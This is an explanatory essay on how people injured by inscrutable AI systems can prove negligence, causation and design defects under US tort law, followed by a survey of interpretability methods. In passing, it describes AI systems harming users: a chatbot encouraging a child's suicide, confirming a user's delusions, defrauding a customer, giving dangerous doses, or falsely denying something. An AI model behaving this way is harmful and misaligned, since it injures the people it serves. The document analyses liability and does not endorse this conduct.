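# Inscrutable AI Systems and the Proof of Due Care and Reasonable Alternative Design

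## What an injured person has to prove when an AI system causes harm

Tort law lets an injured person sue the person or company that wrongfully caused the injury and recover money for the loss. In the United States it is mostly common law, which judges have developed case by case. It applies to a new technology from the start, even without new legislation, so a person injured by an AI system can already sue under it. In most cases she must show that the developer failed to take a safety measure that a careful company would have taken, or sold a design when a safer one was available. She must also show that the missing measure or safer design would probably have prevented her injury.

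Claimants have proved such things about trucks and construction machines for decades. Modern AI makes the proof harder because developers train their models on data rather than writing out the behaviour line by line. Even an expert with full access to a trained model may be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. This difficulty is called inherent inscrutability. It comes from how the system works, so it would remain even if the developer kept no secrets.

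### A chatbot that gives dangerous doses

A hypothetical company runs a health chatbot that occasionally gives dangerous dosage advice when asked about a medicine. Two measures would have made this rarer, but the company used neither. The first is extra fine-tuning, which changes the model itself through further training on selected examples. The second is an output filter, which is separate software that checks each answer before the user sees it and leaves the model unchanged.

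| Fact | Figure |
|---|---|
| Dangerous dosage advice, chatbot as released | 4 in 10,000 medicine conversations |
| Dangerous dosage advice with extra fine-tuning | 1 in 10,000 |
| Dangerous dosage advice with an output filter | 3 in 10,000 |
| Medicine conversations per year | 5 million |
| Dangerous answers that lead to an injury | 1% |
| Cost of an injury | $500,000 |

One of the injured users sues. She has trouble explaining what would have happened to her in particular, because the figures describe all five million conversations together and hers is only one of them.

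### Negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Negligence covers any activity that foreseeably endangers other people.

A negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused her a kind of damage for which courts award compensation. Under California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent, whether the claimant was harmed, and whether the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing that harm. The instruction omits duty because judges decide whether one existed.

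A duty of care is seldom hard to establish when the injury is physical, as it is for the dosage claimant. For other kinds of harm, the lack of a duty can end a case at once. Ramakrishnan imagines a negligent developer whose AI sales agent defrauds a customer, and another whose chatbot holds sexualised conversations with a child and causes severe distress. He argues that neither victim could recover under current negligence doctrine, because the duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm exists only in narrow circumstances.

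Breach is a failure to take the care that a reasonably careful person or firm would have taken in the same situation. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, asks whether a reasonable person would have taken some precaution that the defendant neglected and that would have prevented the harm. Rane points out that the reasonable driver does not text at the wheel, even though the average driver may occasionally do so. Good intentions are no defence. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, the defendant built a haystack on the edge of his land and told a worried neighbour that he would chance a fire. The hay caught fire, and the court held that honestly following his own judgement did not excuse him.

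Rane's question depends on a specific step that the defendant did not take, which lawyers call the untaken precaution. The claimant has to choose that step. In the dosage case, she might choose the extra fine-tuning or the output filter. She then has to prove what that measure would have done for her.

An injured person has to prove causation. The basic test is but-for causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. California includes this test in its "substantial factor" standard: under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The notes to the instruction draw on *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which a driver blamed a defect in her car for her broken ankles. General Motors had substantial evidence that the collision was violent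 enough to break them in any car, and California's highest court held that the jury should have heard an instruction on that theory. The but-for test does not apply when two independent forces were each sufficient to cause the harm, because neither would then count as a cause.

"Conduct" here means only the culpable act or omission, so what happened to the dosage claimant should be compared with what would have happened if the chatbot had had the filter, rather than if there had been no chatbot. Legal theorists discuss this stricter requirement as tortious-aspect causation.

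### Producing evidence and persuading the jury

"Burden of proof" covers two obligations, which the Michigan Courts' guide for trial judges, *Burdens of Proof/Persuasion and Production*, treats separately. A party with the burden of production must present enough evidence for the court to consider an issue. If she doesn't, the judge can decide the issue against her without sending it to the jury. The burden of persuasion determines who loses when the evidence is closely balanced. The burden of production can shift between the parties during a trial, while the burden of persuasion generally stays with the claimant.

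The civil standard of proof is lower than the criminal one. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 200. Obligation to Prove* (2025), jurors need only find a fact "more likely to be true than not true". If they cannot decide, the party with the burden of proof has not met it. California courts have held that a mere possibility of causation is not enough, and that a judge must direct a verdict for the defendant when the probabilities are at best even. The same cases, collected in the Judicial Council's notes to its causation instruction, do not require certainty, since nobody can know for sure what would have happened had the defendant acted otherwise, and jurors may draw on ordinary experience. But the claimant needs an expert witness when the causal question lies beyond common experience, as questions about the inner workings of a language model surely do.

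Ramakrishnan is fairly optimistic that people injured by AI systems can prove breach. When a chatbot encourages a child's suicide, or confirms a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him, the behaviour is so bad that he expects the claimant to find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. He worries that finding this evidence is expensive, which lowers settlements and may deter people from suing. His prediction rests on egregious cases, though. If a dosage error appears in 4 of 10,000 conversations, a developer can much more easily argue that such errors would remain however careful it was.

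### Three kinds of defect

A claimant can also sue under product liability, which depends more on the quality of the product than on the care the company took. It began as a form of strict liability, which makes defendants liable for harm they cause without proof that they were careless. Dean Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, published in Hyperdimensional, gives the example of a neighbour who must pay when their dog slips through the fence and damages a car, however good the fence was. Ball thinks that extending strict liability to manufactured goods was a mistake that flooded the courts and drove useful products off the market. He mentions negligence as a more lenient option for AI, but he is sceptical of AI liability reformers in general because their arguments closely resemble those once used to justify that extension.

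The extension came largely through the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose Restatements summarise the common law for courts to adopt or ignore. Section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) makes a commercial seller liable for harm caused by a product sold "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if the seller exercised "all possible care". CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter in an open legal textbook, reports that the vast majority of states adopted the section. In 1998 the Institute published a *Restatement (Third)* on products, which divides defects into manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings.

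The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1202. Strict Liability* (2025) defines a manufacturing defect as a difference from the maker's design or specifications, or from other typical units of the same line. The standard example is one cracked part among a million sound ones. *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI reprints, shows how strict courts can be about proof. A nearly new pickup truck lurched and hit two parked cars, and its rear axle assembly was found in pieces. The owner argued that the assembly had failed and caused the crash, while Ford argued that the crash had broken the assembly. A jury awarded the owner $215,380, but the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jurors that they must find a deviation from Ford's specifications. The court added that a product's failure does not generally prove a defect in Texas, and that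 the claimant has to identify the specific fault.

This category fits the dosage chatbot poorly. Everyone who uses it gets the same trained model, so there is no faulty unit to compare with the others, and Ramakrishnan doubts that "manufacturing defect" is the right label even for a model's worst flaws.

A product has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced its foreseeable risks and their absence leaves it not reasonably safe. The dosage claimant could argue that the chatbot should have told users to check every dose with a pharmacist. She would then have to persuade the jury that she would have followed that advice.

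### Two tests for a bad design

Design defects matter most for AI and are also the hardest to prove, because a badly designed product still matches its plans. Courts use two tests for design defects.

Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh the dangers of a design against its benefits. The version in § 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third)* relies on a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer version of the product. A design is defective if that alternative could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and its omission "renders the product not reasonably safe". According to the textbook chapter from CALI, this section has been controversial, partly because it appears to require claimants to prove an alternative design, rather than treating it as one useful kind of evidence among others.

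Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect. The test covers the use the maker intended and any other use it could reasonably have foreseen. The injured person does not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

California accepts either test under its Supreme Court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when co-workers saw the load start to tip and shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. His experts said the loader lacked stabilising arms, a roll bar, seat belts, an automatic lock on the levelling lever and a "park" position. The maker's experts replied that the arms would have turned the loader into a crane and that seat belts would have slowed an operator's escape. An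 engineer could point to each of these features on a drawing, and both sides could argue sensibly about what it would have done on that slope.

The Supreme Court of California listed considerations for weighing a design's benefits against its risks: how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was mechanically feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users. The court also held that once the claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must persuade the jury that the benefits outweigh the risks, because the relevant facts are "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". This is a real help to someone facing an AI company, but she must still prove causation before the burden shifts.

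The consumer-expectations test looks more promising for the dosage claimant, if she can use it. A judge first decides whether ordinary users can form minimum safety expectations about the product in the circumstances of the accident. Under case law quoted in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a complicated product can still qualify, and its maker cannot then defend itself with expert evidence on risks and benefits. A user who asks how many tablets of a common painkiller are safe, and receives a dangerous number, seems to have a decent argument. The argument is weaker for a question about a rare interaction between two prescription drugs, because few ordinary people know how reliable an answer to expect.

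The strictness of liability for design defects is open to dispute. The Supreme Court of California insisted that the jury judges the product, with hindsight, and that a maker who took every reasonable precaution can still lose. Twenty years later, a lower California court in *Lambert v. General Motors* saw "no practical difference" between negligence and strict liability where the claim depends on a design defect. Hyperdimensional likewise describes the 1998 Restatement as a move towards negligence for design cases. In practice, a claimant who sues on risk-utility grounds has to prove much the same things as one who sues for negligence, and has to identify a safer version of the product.

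Whether software is a product is unsettled. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe software as part movable good and part professional service, and claims for harm from a service usually fall under negligence.

### How developers make a model

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the function. The programmer of a dosage calculator, for example, types in a maximum dose for each drug, and after an accident an expert could find the line with the wrong number. Ramakrishnan contrasts this with a modern AI model, which consists of a vast quantity of numbers, called weights, that the input is multiplied through to produce the output.

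Engineers choose a model's architecture, the high-level structure that organises its weights, and collect a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, but they don't choose the weights one by one. The weights start out more or less random. In pretraining, a learning algorithm gives the model the opening of a sentence, such as "The cat sat on a", compares the predicted next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly better next time. It does this over and over. The resulting model can only predict the next token (a word or a piece of one).

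Fine-tuning makes this predictor useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example instructions paired with good responses, which people or other AI systems prepare. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works by trial and error. The developer trains a separate reward model on human judgements, the reward model scores the main model's answers, and training shifts the main model's weights towards answers that score well. A newer method rewards correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Models trained this way began to produce long intermediate reasoning before they answered because it raised their success rate on hard problems, although their developers had not written a rule requiring it.

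The developer then builds a system around the trained model. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions. Filters and monitoring software screen for dangerous requests and answers, and some services check a user's age or profession before unlocking certain abilities. A company that runs the model on its own computers can keep adjusting these measures after release. Once a company publishes the weights, however, anyone with modest skill can train the safeguards away. Ramakrishnan calls even the protections on closed systems "decidedly imperfect" and cites the UK AI Security Institute, which found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

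Developers therefore make many decisions, some of which produce design features. A design feature is something a company chose and could describe in a specification, such as a content filter, stored memory or an age check. A learned feature is a pattern inside the trained model, often a direction in its internal activity, that researchers link to a concept. The output filter in the dosage case is clearly a design feature. Extra fine-tuning is harder to classify, because the company can describe the training it would have run but perhaps not the change inside the model that would have made the answers safer.

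### The argument in four premises

One can argue from the law and the technology that inscrutable systems leave injured people without the proof they need, but each step of that argument is open to challenge.

1. *The claimant must name a precaution the developer should have taken or a design it should have used.* The concepts of due care and reasonable alternative design test how specific she has to be. She may not need to name anything where a consumer-expectations claim or strict liability is available, or under the malfunction doctrine, which lets a court infer a defect or a breach from the way a product failed.

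2. *She must show that the precaution or design would probably have prevented this harm.* But-for causation supplies the test, and its stricter relative, tortious-aspect causation, fixes the comparison. The probability of necessity puts a number on it: the probability that an injury which did occur would not have occurred under the alternative.

3. *The safety-relevant behaviour of a trained model may not follow from a few features that anyone can describe.* This is a claim about machines, and it depends on what inherent inscrutability amounts to and on how much of a model's behaviour researchers can account for with learned features.

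4. *So a description of the system's features may settle neither what the developer should have done nor whether it would have helped.* Controlled experiments and the developer's own records test how much this matters, because a description is only one kind of evidence. Someone could obtain the three error rates for the dosage chatbot by running three versions of it and counting the dangerous answers, without understanding how any of them works.

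## What inherent inscrutability means

An expert with full access to the dosage chatbot could rerun the injured user's conversation, look up every number the model computes, and still be unable to explain the dangerous dose. Lawyers and computer scientists often call this inherent inscrutability "opacity", but they also use that word for obstacles that are much easier to remove.

### What remains after full disclosure

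Jenna Burrell (2016) divided the opacity of algorithms into three kinds: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical skill among the people affected, and a mismatch between machine-learned procedures and human reasoning. Building on her division, Selbst and Barocas (2018) point out in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that secrecy and the need for expertise have little to do with machine learning as such; a bank, for example, can hide its lending rules without using a computer.

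*The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (Cofone, 2026) gives an example of secrecy. The American insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after a hospital stay, and for years it fought to limit what it had to disclose about the tool. According to a lawsuit, roughly nine in ten appeals against the resulting denials of coverage succeeded, but fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed. The company knew both figures, which are alarming even to someone who doesn't understand the model. A court can order a company to hand over such information.

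Lack of skill also has a remedy. A lawyer who can't read a file of weights can hire someone who can, though that may be expensive.

Neither remedy removes the mismatch, and only the mismatch counts as inherent inscrutability. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) describes it as an inability to provide "human-scale reasoning" from complex models and treats it as intrinsic to certain AI systems. Researchers have developed methods for explaining models, but the explanations can be unstable or hard to understand. According to the paper, opacity will therefore probably remain one of the most serious problems for victims who have to prove causation.

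### Models too complex to follow, and models that are merely strange

Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". Their test, which comes from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is whether a person can take an input and work out the model's output mentally. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) describes a model that easily passes this test because it predicts a runner's mile time just by multiplying height, weight and age by three fixed numbers and adding the results.

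Selbst and Barocas list four mathematical properties that affect how hard a model is to simulate, and a dosage calculator illustrates them. If it recommends 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, it is *linear*, because each extra kilogram adds the same amount. A cap of 500 milligrams makes it non-linear. It is still *monotonic*, since a heavier patient never gets a smaller dose, and *continuous*, since a tiny change in weight never makes the dose jump. A rule that halves the dose at 65 makes it discontinuous. The last property is *dimensionality*, the number of variables, and the calculator has only two, weight and age. It is easy to follow even with the cap and the age rule. A language model is much harder to follow because it takes in thousands of words, and the effect of each can depend on all the others.

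Mental simulation is a demanding test, since nobody could run a large company's payroll program in their head, even though an accountant could trace any single payslip. Selbst and Barocas allow for partial simulation, in which a person understands how some of the inputs affect the output, and this may be enough for a lawsuit about one output. They also set aside the problem that a neural network can develop features of its own that have no equivalent in human thought. This problem matters more for chatbots than for the credit scores they mainly had in mind, because experts usually choose the variables in a credit model, such as length of employment.

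A model can also be easy to follow and still baffling. Selbst and Barocas quote the law professor Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers using the fruit people eat for breakfast to choose which style of shoe to advertise to them. The rule is clear, but nobody can say why it works. Selbst and Barocas call such rules "nonintuitive" and worry about them because it is hard to judge whether a decision was justified without knowing why a factor matters.

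This is a smaller problem for the dosage claimant. Suppose tests showed that the chatbot gave dangerous doses mostly when users typed the drug's name in capital letters. The company could convert every question to lower case and check whether the errors stopped, even if nobody found out why capitals mattered. The claimant could then point to a precaution the company had not taken.

### Strong and weak black boxes

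Bathaee sorts AI systems by how much an investigator can learn about them. With a strong black box, nobody can tell how the AI reached a decision, which information determined it, or which variables mattered most, even by analysing its outputs afterwards. A weak black box is also opaque, but investigators can probe it and rank the variables loosely by importance. Bathaee expects legal tests of intent and causation to fail in most cases for strong black boxes and to still work to a limited extent for weak ones.

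He concedes that both types are idealisations. It is hard to think of a real system that would be a strong black box to an expert who can run it at will. The dosage expert could change the patient's age in the question or remove the drug's brand name, and see whether the answer changed. It is less clear what a ranking of variables would mean for a chatbot, because the same word may matter a lot in one question and very little in the next.

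*When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (Snoswell, Fraser and Simcock, 2022) gives a classic example of successful probing. An AI system classified a picture of a husky as a wolf, and an explanation method revealed that the system had focused on the snow in the background. This finding explained one error but left most of the network as obscure as before.

The same three researchers wrote *AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation* (2022), which applies such methods to lawsuits. Dela Cruz (2022), summarising the paper in *Dr Aaron Snoswell and Dr Henry Fraser presenting at ACM FAccT 2022*, describes opacity as "the difficulty of determining how and why complex AI systems make predictions". The researchers want explanations to fit the specific facts that a claimant has to prove. They start with an Australian case in which a regulator accused the hotel-booking company Trivago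 of misleading its customers. Fraser and Stardust (2025), in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, call it one of the more promising Australian cases on automated decisions. The regulator's expert lacked full access to the ranking algorithm, but could still show that the algorithm's behaviour didn't match the company's promise of the "best price". The regulator had to prove what the algorithm did, without needing to explain fully why it did so.

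It therefore makes sense to define inscrutability relative to a question. A system is inherently inscrutable on a question if, because of how the system works, an expert with full access cannot answer it in terms a person can follow. Anyone with access to the dosage chatbot can count how often it gives dangerous advice, so it is not inscrutable on that question, but it may well be inscrutable on why it gave this user a dangerous answer.

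### Unpredictability, randomness, autonomy and complexity

Official documents often conflate inscrutability with related properties, such as unpredictability and limited user control. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* reports on a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body that sets out how English law applies to new technology. The statement defines AI simply as "a technology that is autonomous", and uses "autonomous" to cover an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning and the user's limited control. Bathaee's general definition of the black box problem likewise combines being unable to understand an AI's decisions with being unable to predict them.

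Each of these properties can occur in a system that people understand well:

| Property | Meaning | Example without inscrutability |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Nobody can tell in advance what the system will do | A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), whose path depends on minute differences in the starting push |
| Randomness | The same input can lead to different outputs by chance | A fair die |
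| Autonomy | The system acts without a person's involvement at the time | A thermostat that turns on the heating at night |
| Complexity | The system has a great many parts or rules | A payroll program with a million lines of tax and pension rules |

A double pendulum obeys simple laws that involve no chance. A throw of a die is unpredictable, but the odds are easy to work out. A thermostat does nothing surprising, and a payroll program calculates the same payslip every time it is given the same inputs.

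Inscrutability can also occur without the other properties. It may be impossible to explain why a neural network recommends a particular dose to a doctor, even if it always gives the same recommendation for the same patient data. Such a network is not random, and the hospital can find out what it will recommend for a given patient by running a copy first. It is not autonomous either, because the doctor makes the decision. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI’s Human Users*, found that most AI tools of the time assisted human decisions in this way.

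A system can be inscrutable even if its structure is fairly simple. Bathaee's example is the support vector machine, an older technique that sorts cases by drawing a boundary between them. If it uses only height and weight to predict whether someone is male or female, the boundary is a line on a graph. With a third variable, the boundary becomes a plane. With hundreds of variables, nobody can picture it, even though the method is "shallow" compared with a neural network.

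Randomness in chatbots is especially easy to confuse with inscrutability. A chatbot usually picks each next token partly by chance, so the same question about a medicine may get a safe answer one day and a dangerous one the next. Engineers can, in principle, fix the random numbers so that the model gives the same answer each time. This makes the dangerous answer reproducible, which is useful for testing, but no easier to explain.

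### Two borderline cases

Some systems may be explicable in principle, but only with an enormous amount of time or money. Reading out a model's 100 billion weights at one per second would take more than 3,000 years and produce a list of numbers rather than a reason. Suppose researchers could explain one dangerous answer in five years for $100 million. Selbst and Barocas write of "practical" inspection, which suggests that such a model is still inscrutable. That seems right in a lawsuit over a $500,000 injury, because the cost comes from how the model works.

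A model is not inherently inscrutable if a competent expert could explain its answer for $50,000 but the claimant can't afford it. She faces a serious but familiar obstacle, the cost of litigation. No sharp line separates the two situations, and better research tools can turn an inscrutable model into one that is merely expensive to explain. A court that finds a model inscrutable in 2026 may therefore have to reconsider the same model in 2030.

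The other borderline case is a system that its own developer cannot explain. In October 2026 OpenAI said that it had no satisfying explanation for a false denial by one of its AI agents. Cofone notes that even the engineers who built a system often cannot say exactly why an input produced a particular output. A developer has access to the system and presumably the expertise to study it, so its failure to explain the system is decent evidence of inherent inscrutability, but not proof. The developer may have kept poor records or given up early, and a company that expects a lawsuit has little reason to search hard for an embarrassing answer. Failure by independent experts with the same access would be more convincing.

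### Is "black box" a misleading metaphor?

In computer science, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible while its internal workings are hidden. Kim (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* that the term misleads people about AI. Kim quotes a machine-learning researcher on a self-driving car that goes off the road. The car applied a deterministic computation to its input, using parameter values that resulted from the model its engineers chose, the data they trained it on and the details of the learning algorithm. On this view, the process is transparent from beginning to end. It may be very complex, but that does not make it fundamentally impossible to explain.

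Kim mainly criticizes the European Commission, which described AI systems as autonomous, opaque and unpredictable in its preparatory work on AI liability. The Commission concluded that victims might find it very hard or impossible to link a harmful output to a human act or omission. Kim replies that what the Commission calls autonomy is really automation, because people have to plan and configure every computation beforehand. Humans still control AI systems, though many people share that control. Kim fears that courts and legislators who overlook this will underestimate how much people can do to prevent harm, and fail to hold them liable when they should.

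Cofone accepts that some systems are too complex for anyone to explain completely, but he denies that this puts them beyond scrutiny. Their engineers can still report the data they used, the tests they ran and the error rates they found.

Much of this is right. Inscrutability does not require a machine with a will of its own, and a company that knows its error rates should not be able to use its model's complexity as an excuse. But every output of the car's network, safe or dangerous, comes from a computation with parameters that training produced. The explanation of the car would therefore be just as true if the car had stayed on the road, so a court cannot learn from it why the car crashed.

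The dosage company may likewise know where its training text came from, how the learning algorithm adjusted the weights and how many answers in 10,000 are dangerous. But it may not know what led the model to the answer that injured the claimant, or what change inside the model would have made that answer safe. This gap is much narrower than "black box" suggests, but the missing facts are among those the claimant may need to prove.

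## Why a model's behaviour may not reduce to a few features

An expert trying to explain the dangerous dose would probably look for features, a few facts about the system from which its behaviour follows. This sometimes works. But "feature" has two different meanings here, and it is easy to show that something is true of one kind of feature and then assume it is true of the other.

### Design features and learned features

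The output filter that the dosage company left out is a design feature. A learned feature, by contrast, might be a direction in the chatbot's internal activity that becomes strong whenever a text mentions an overdose. Nobody would have chosen it, and nobody would know about it without looking. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

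A filter's effect can be measured without understanding the model's learned features, because the filter processes only finished answers. So even if those features are too entangled to interpret, as the company might argue, it doesn't follow that nobody can say whether a filter would have helped.

Two chatbots can have the same filter, memory and age check but different weights, so they may answer the same question differently. A claimant would therefore be wrong to argue that an expert should be able to work out a chatbot's behaviour from a list of its dozen or so design features. Discovering a learned feature that controls some behaviour also does not show that the company could have used it to control that behaviour when it released the product.

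### When only a combination is dangerous

Even someone who knows all the relevant conditions may not be able to explain a model's behaviour briefly, because the conditions can interact. A companion chatbot might encourage self-harm only when a conversation is long, takes the form of fiction and contains a sign of distress. These conditions are properties of the conversation, not design features or learned features, although the model may well have learned features that track them. Suppose each condition holds in 10% of a million conversations, independently of the others.

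| What an observer knows about a conversation | Conversations | Harmful ones | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| It is long | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| It is long and fictional | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| It is long, fictional and shows distress | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

Someone who predicted harm from length alone would be wrong 99 times out of 100. Length still makes harm ten times as likely, so a statistician with enough data would notice the correlation. In other interactions, neither condition alone correlates with harm. If harm occurs when exactly one of two conditions holds, and each holds independently in half of all conversations, then half of the conversations are harmful whether or not the first condition holds. The same is true of the second, so harm can be predicted only by checking both.

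Twenty yes/no conditions can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. The dosage chatbot has 5 million medicine conversations a year, an average of fewer than five per combination. That is far too few to detect an error that appears 4 times in 10,000.

Testing is more feasible than that number suggests. If the harm depends on no more than three of the twenty conditions, the tests need to cover only 9,120 patterns, because there are 1,140 possible trios and each has eight yes/no patterns. Each test conversation sets all twenty conditions, so it covers one pattern for every trio, or 1,140 patterns at once. A company could cover them all, even if it repeated each test many times. The bigger problem is that the harm may depend on a condition nobody thought to list.

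A feature that predicts harm poorly can still offer a way to prevent it. Conversation length is a poor predictor, but capping it would stop every harmful case in the table. The cap would also cut short 99 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

### Superposition

A tester can write down twenty properties of a conversation, but it is less obvious what to write down about the inside of the model. For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in one layer after another. A neuron is one position in such a list. If each neuron stood for one concept, an expert could look up the "overdose" neuron and see whether it was active.

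Most neurons don't respond to just one kind of thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, computer code and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. An expert can infer very little from a high value, because any of these inputs could have caused it.

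The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a particular mixture of many neurons, called a direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the problem with colours. A network with two neurons could represent red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1), but that leaves no neuron for a third colour. It could instead represent the three colours as directions 120 degrees apart, and measure the amount of red by how far a point lies along the red direction. A purely red point scores 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the other colours, so the reading is exact if later layers treat negative scores as zero. But if all three colours are present in equal amounts, they cancel out, and the network can't distinguish this from no colour at all.

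Superposition works when few concepts are present at once and the network can tolerate some interference between them. Real models have thousands of neurons per layer, which leaves room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions that barely interfere. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, rare concepts are the natural candidates for this sharing, while common or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

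Superposition also brings back the problem of combinations on a much larger scale. A layer with 100 neurons might represent 3,200 features, with 20 active at a time. That allows more than 10⁵¹ combinations of active features.

Superposition is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons don't prove it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a network can have them even with enough dimensions to give every concept its own perpendicular direction. If two of those directions lie at an angle to the neurons, each neuron responds to both concepts. Whether or not the hypothesis is true, the expert can't interpret the model one neuron at a time and needs a method for finding the directions.

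### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known method is the sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. It rewrites a list of activations *x* as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a direction, and each *z* is a number that gives its strength, usually zero. Training looks for directions that make the following quantity small, where *x̂* is the reconstruction on the right-hand side above:

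‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The squared difference penalises a poor reconstruction, the sum penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers, or another language model, then read the texts that strongly activate a direction and label it, for example as "legal terminology". These directions are the learned features that most recent papers discuss.

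The usual measure of how much a sparse autoencoder captures is explained variance, which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average and 1 if it is perfect. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a good score means that the autoencoder has found the right directions. They trained four modern types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were the most common ones, so an autoencoder with a good score could still miss the feature behind a rare error.

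Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose key parts were fixed at random values or kept close to them. The partly random versions did almost as well, scoring 0.87 on the interpretability of their features, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. A plausible label and a good benchmark score are therefore weak evidence that the model uses a feature.

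Features also divide concepts in awkward ways. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder that learns one feature for commas and another for question marks but none for punctuation in general, which is known as splitting. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate in cases that a more specific feature covers. If another feature detects the name Lily, the feature for female names may end up meaning "female name except for Lily". Both problems arise because the training objective penalises two active features more than one. *C²R* (2026) proves this for a simple case with two features and proposes a remedy that compares features across many samples. An expert who searched the dosage chatbot for an "overdose" feature might find one that detected overdoses of every drug except the one the claimant took.

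Two experts may not even find the same features, because training starts from random numbers, determined by a "seed", and a different seed can produce a different dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features in a dictionary of 512 had a match under another seed, but only 54.5% did in a dictionary of 32,768. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites an earlier finding of about 30%. Small dictionaries are much more consistent, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average of 93.3% for a dictionary of 15 features. Fifteen features may be enough to describe broad kinds of reasoning, but they are hardly enough to distinguish one drug from another.

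Part of this instability is harmless, because different sets of features can correctly describe the same activity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that individual autoencoder features changed with the seed, while groups of them kept spanning the same region of the model's activity. But even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show which set of features to use. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct a signal that varies along a single direction, and that two of them can have almost no features in common.

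### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing tries to show how a model's active features produced an answer, which a list of those features doesn't show. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes one version of the method. Researchers first train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It uses features that people can label to imitate what certain blocks of the model compute. They substitute the transcoder for those blocks to obtain a "replacement model". For a single prompt, they then draw a graph of how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and finally to the next token. The full graph can have millions of connections, so they prune it, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Finally, they strengthen or weaken features in the original model and check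 whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

In one of their examples, the model continued "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for producing their first letters, to the final output. The word "National" had hardly any visible influence. The researchers suspect it mainly affected the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another. Their method takes the attention pattern as given, so it traces what information moved but doesn't explain why.

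The best replacement model of a small 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, after the researchers excluded prompts that were too easy and those the original got wrong. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reached 59% in its replication. The researchers make the match exact for a given prompt by adding unexplained correction terms to the graph.

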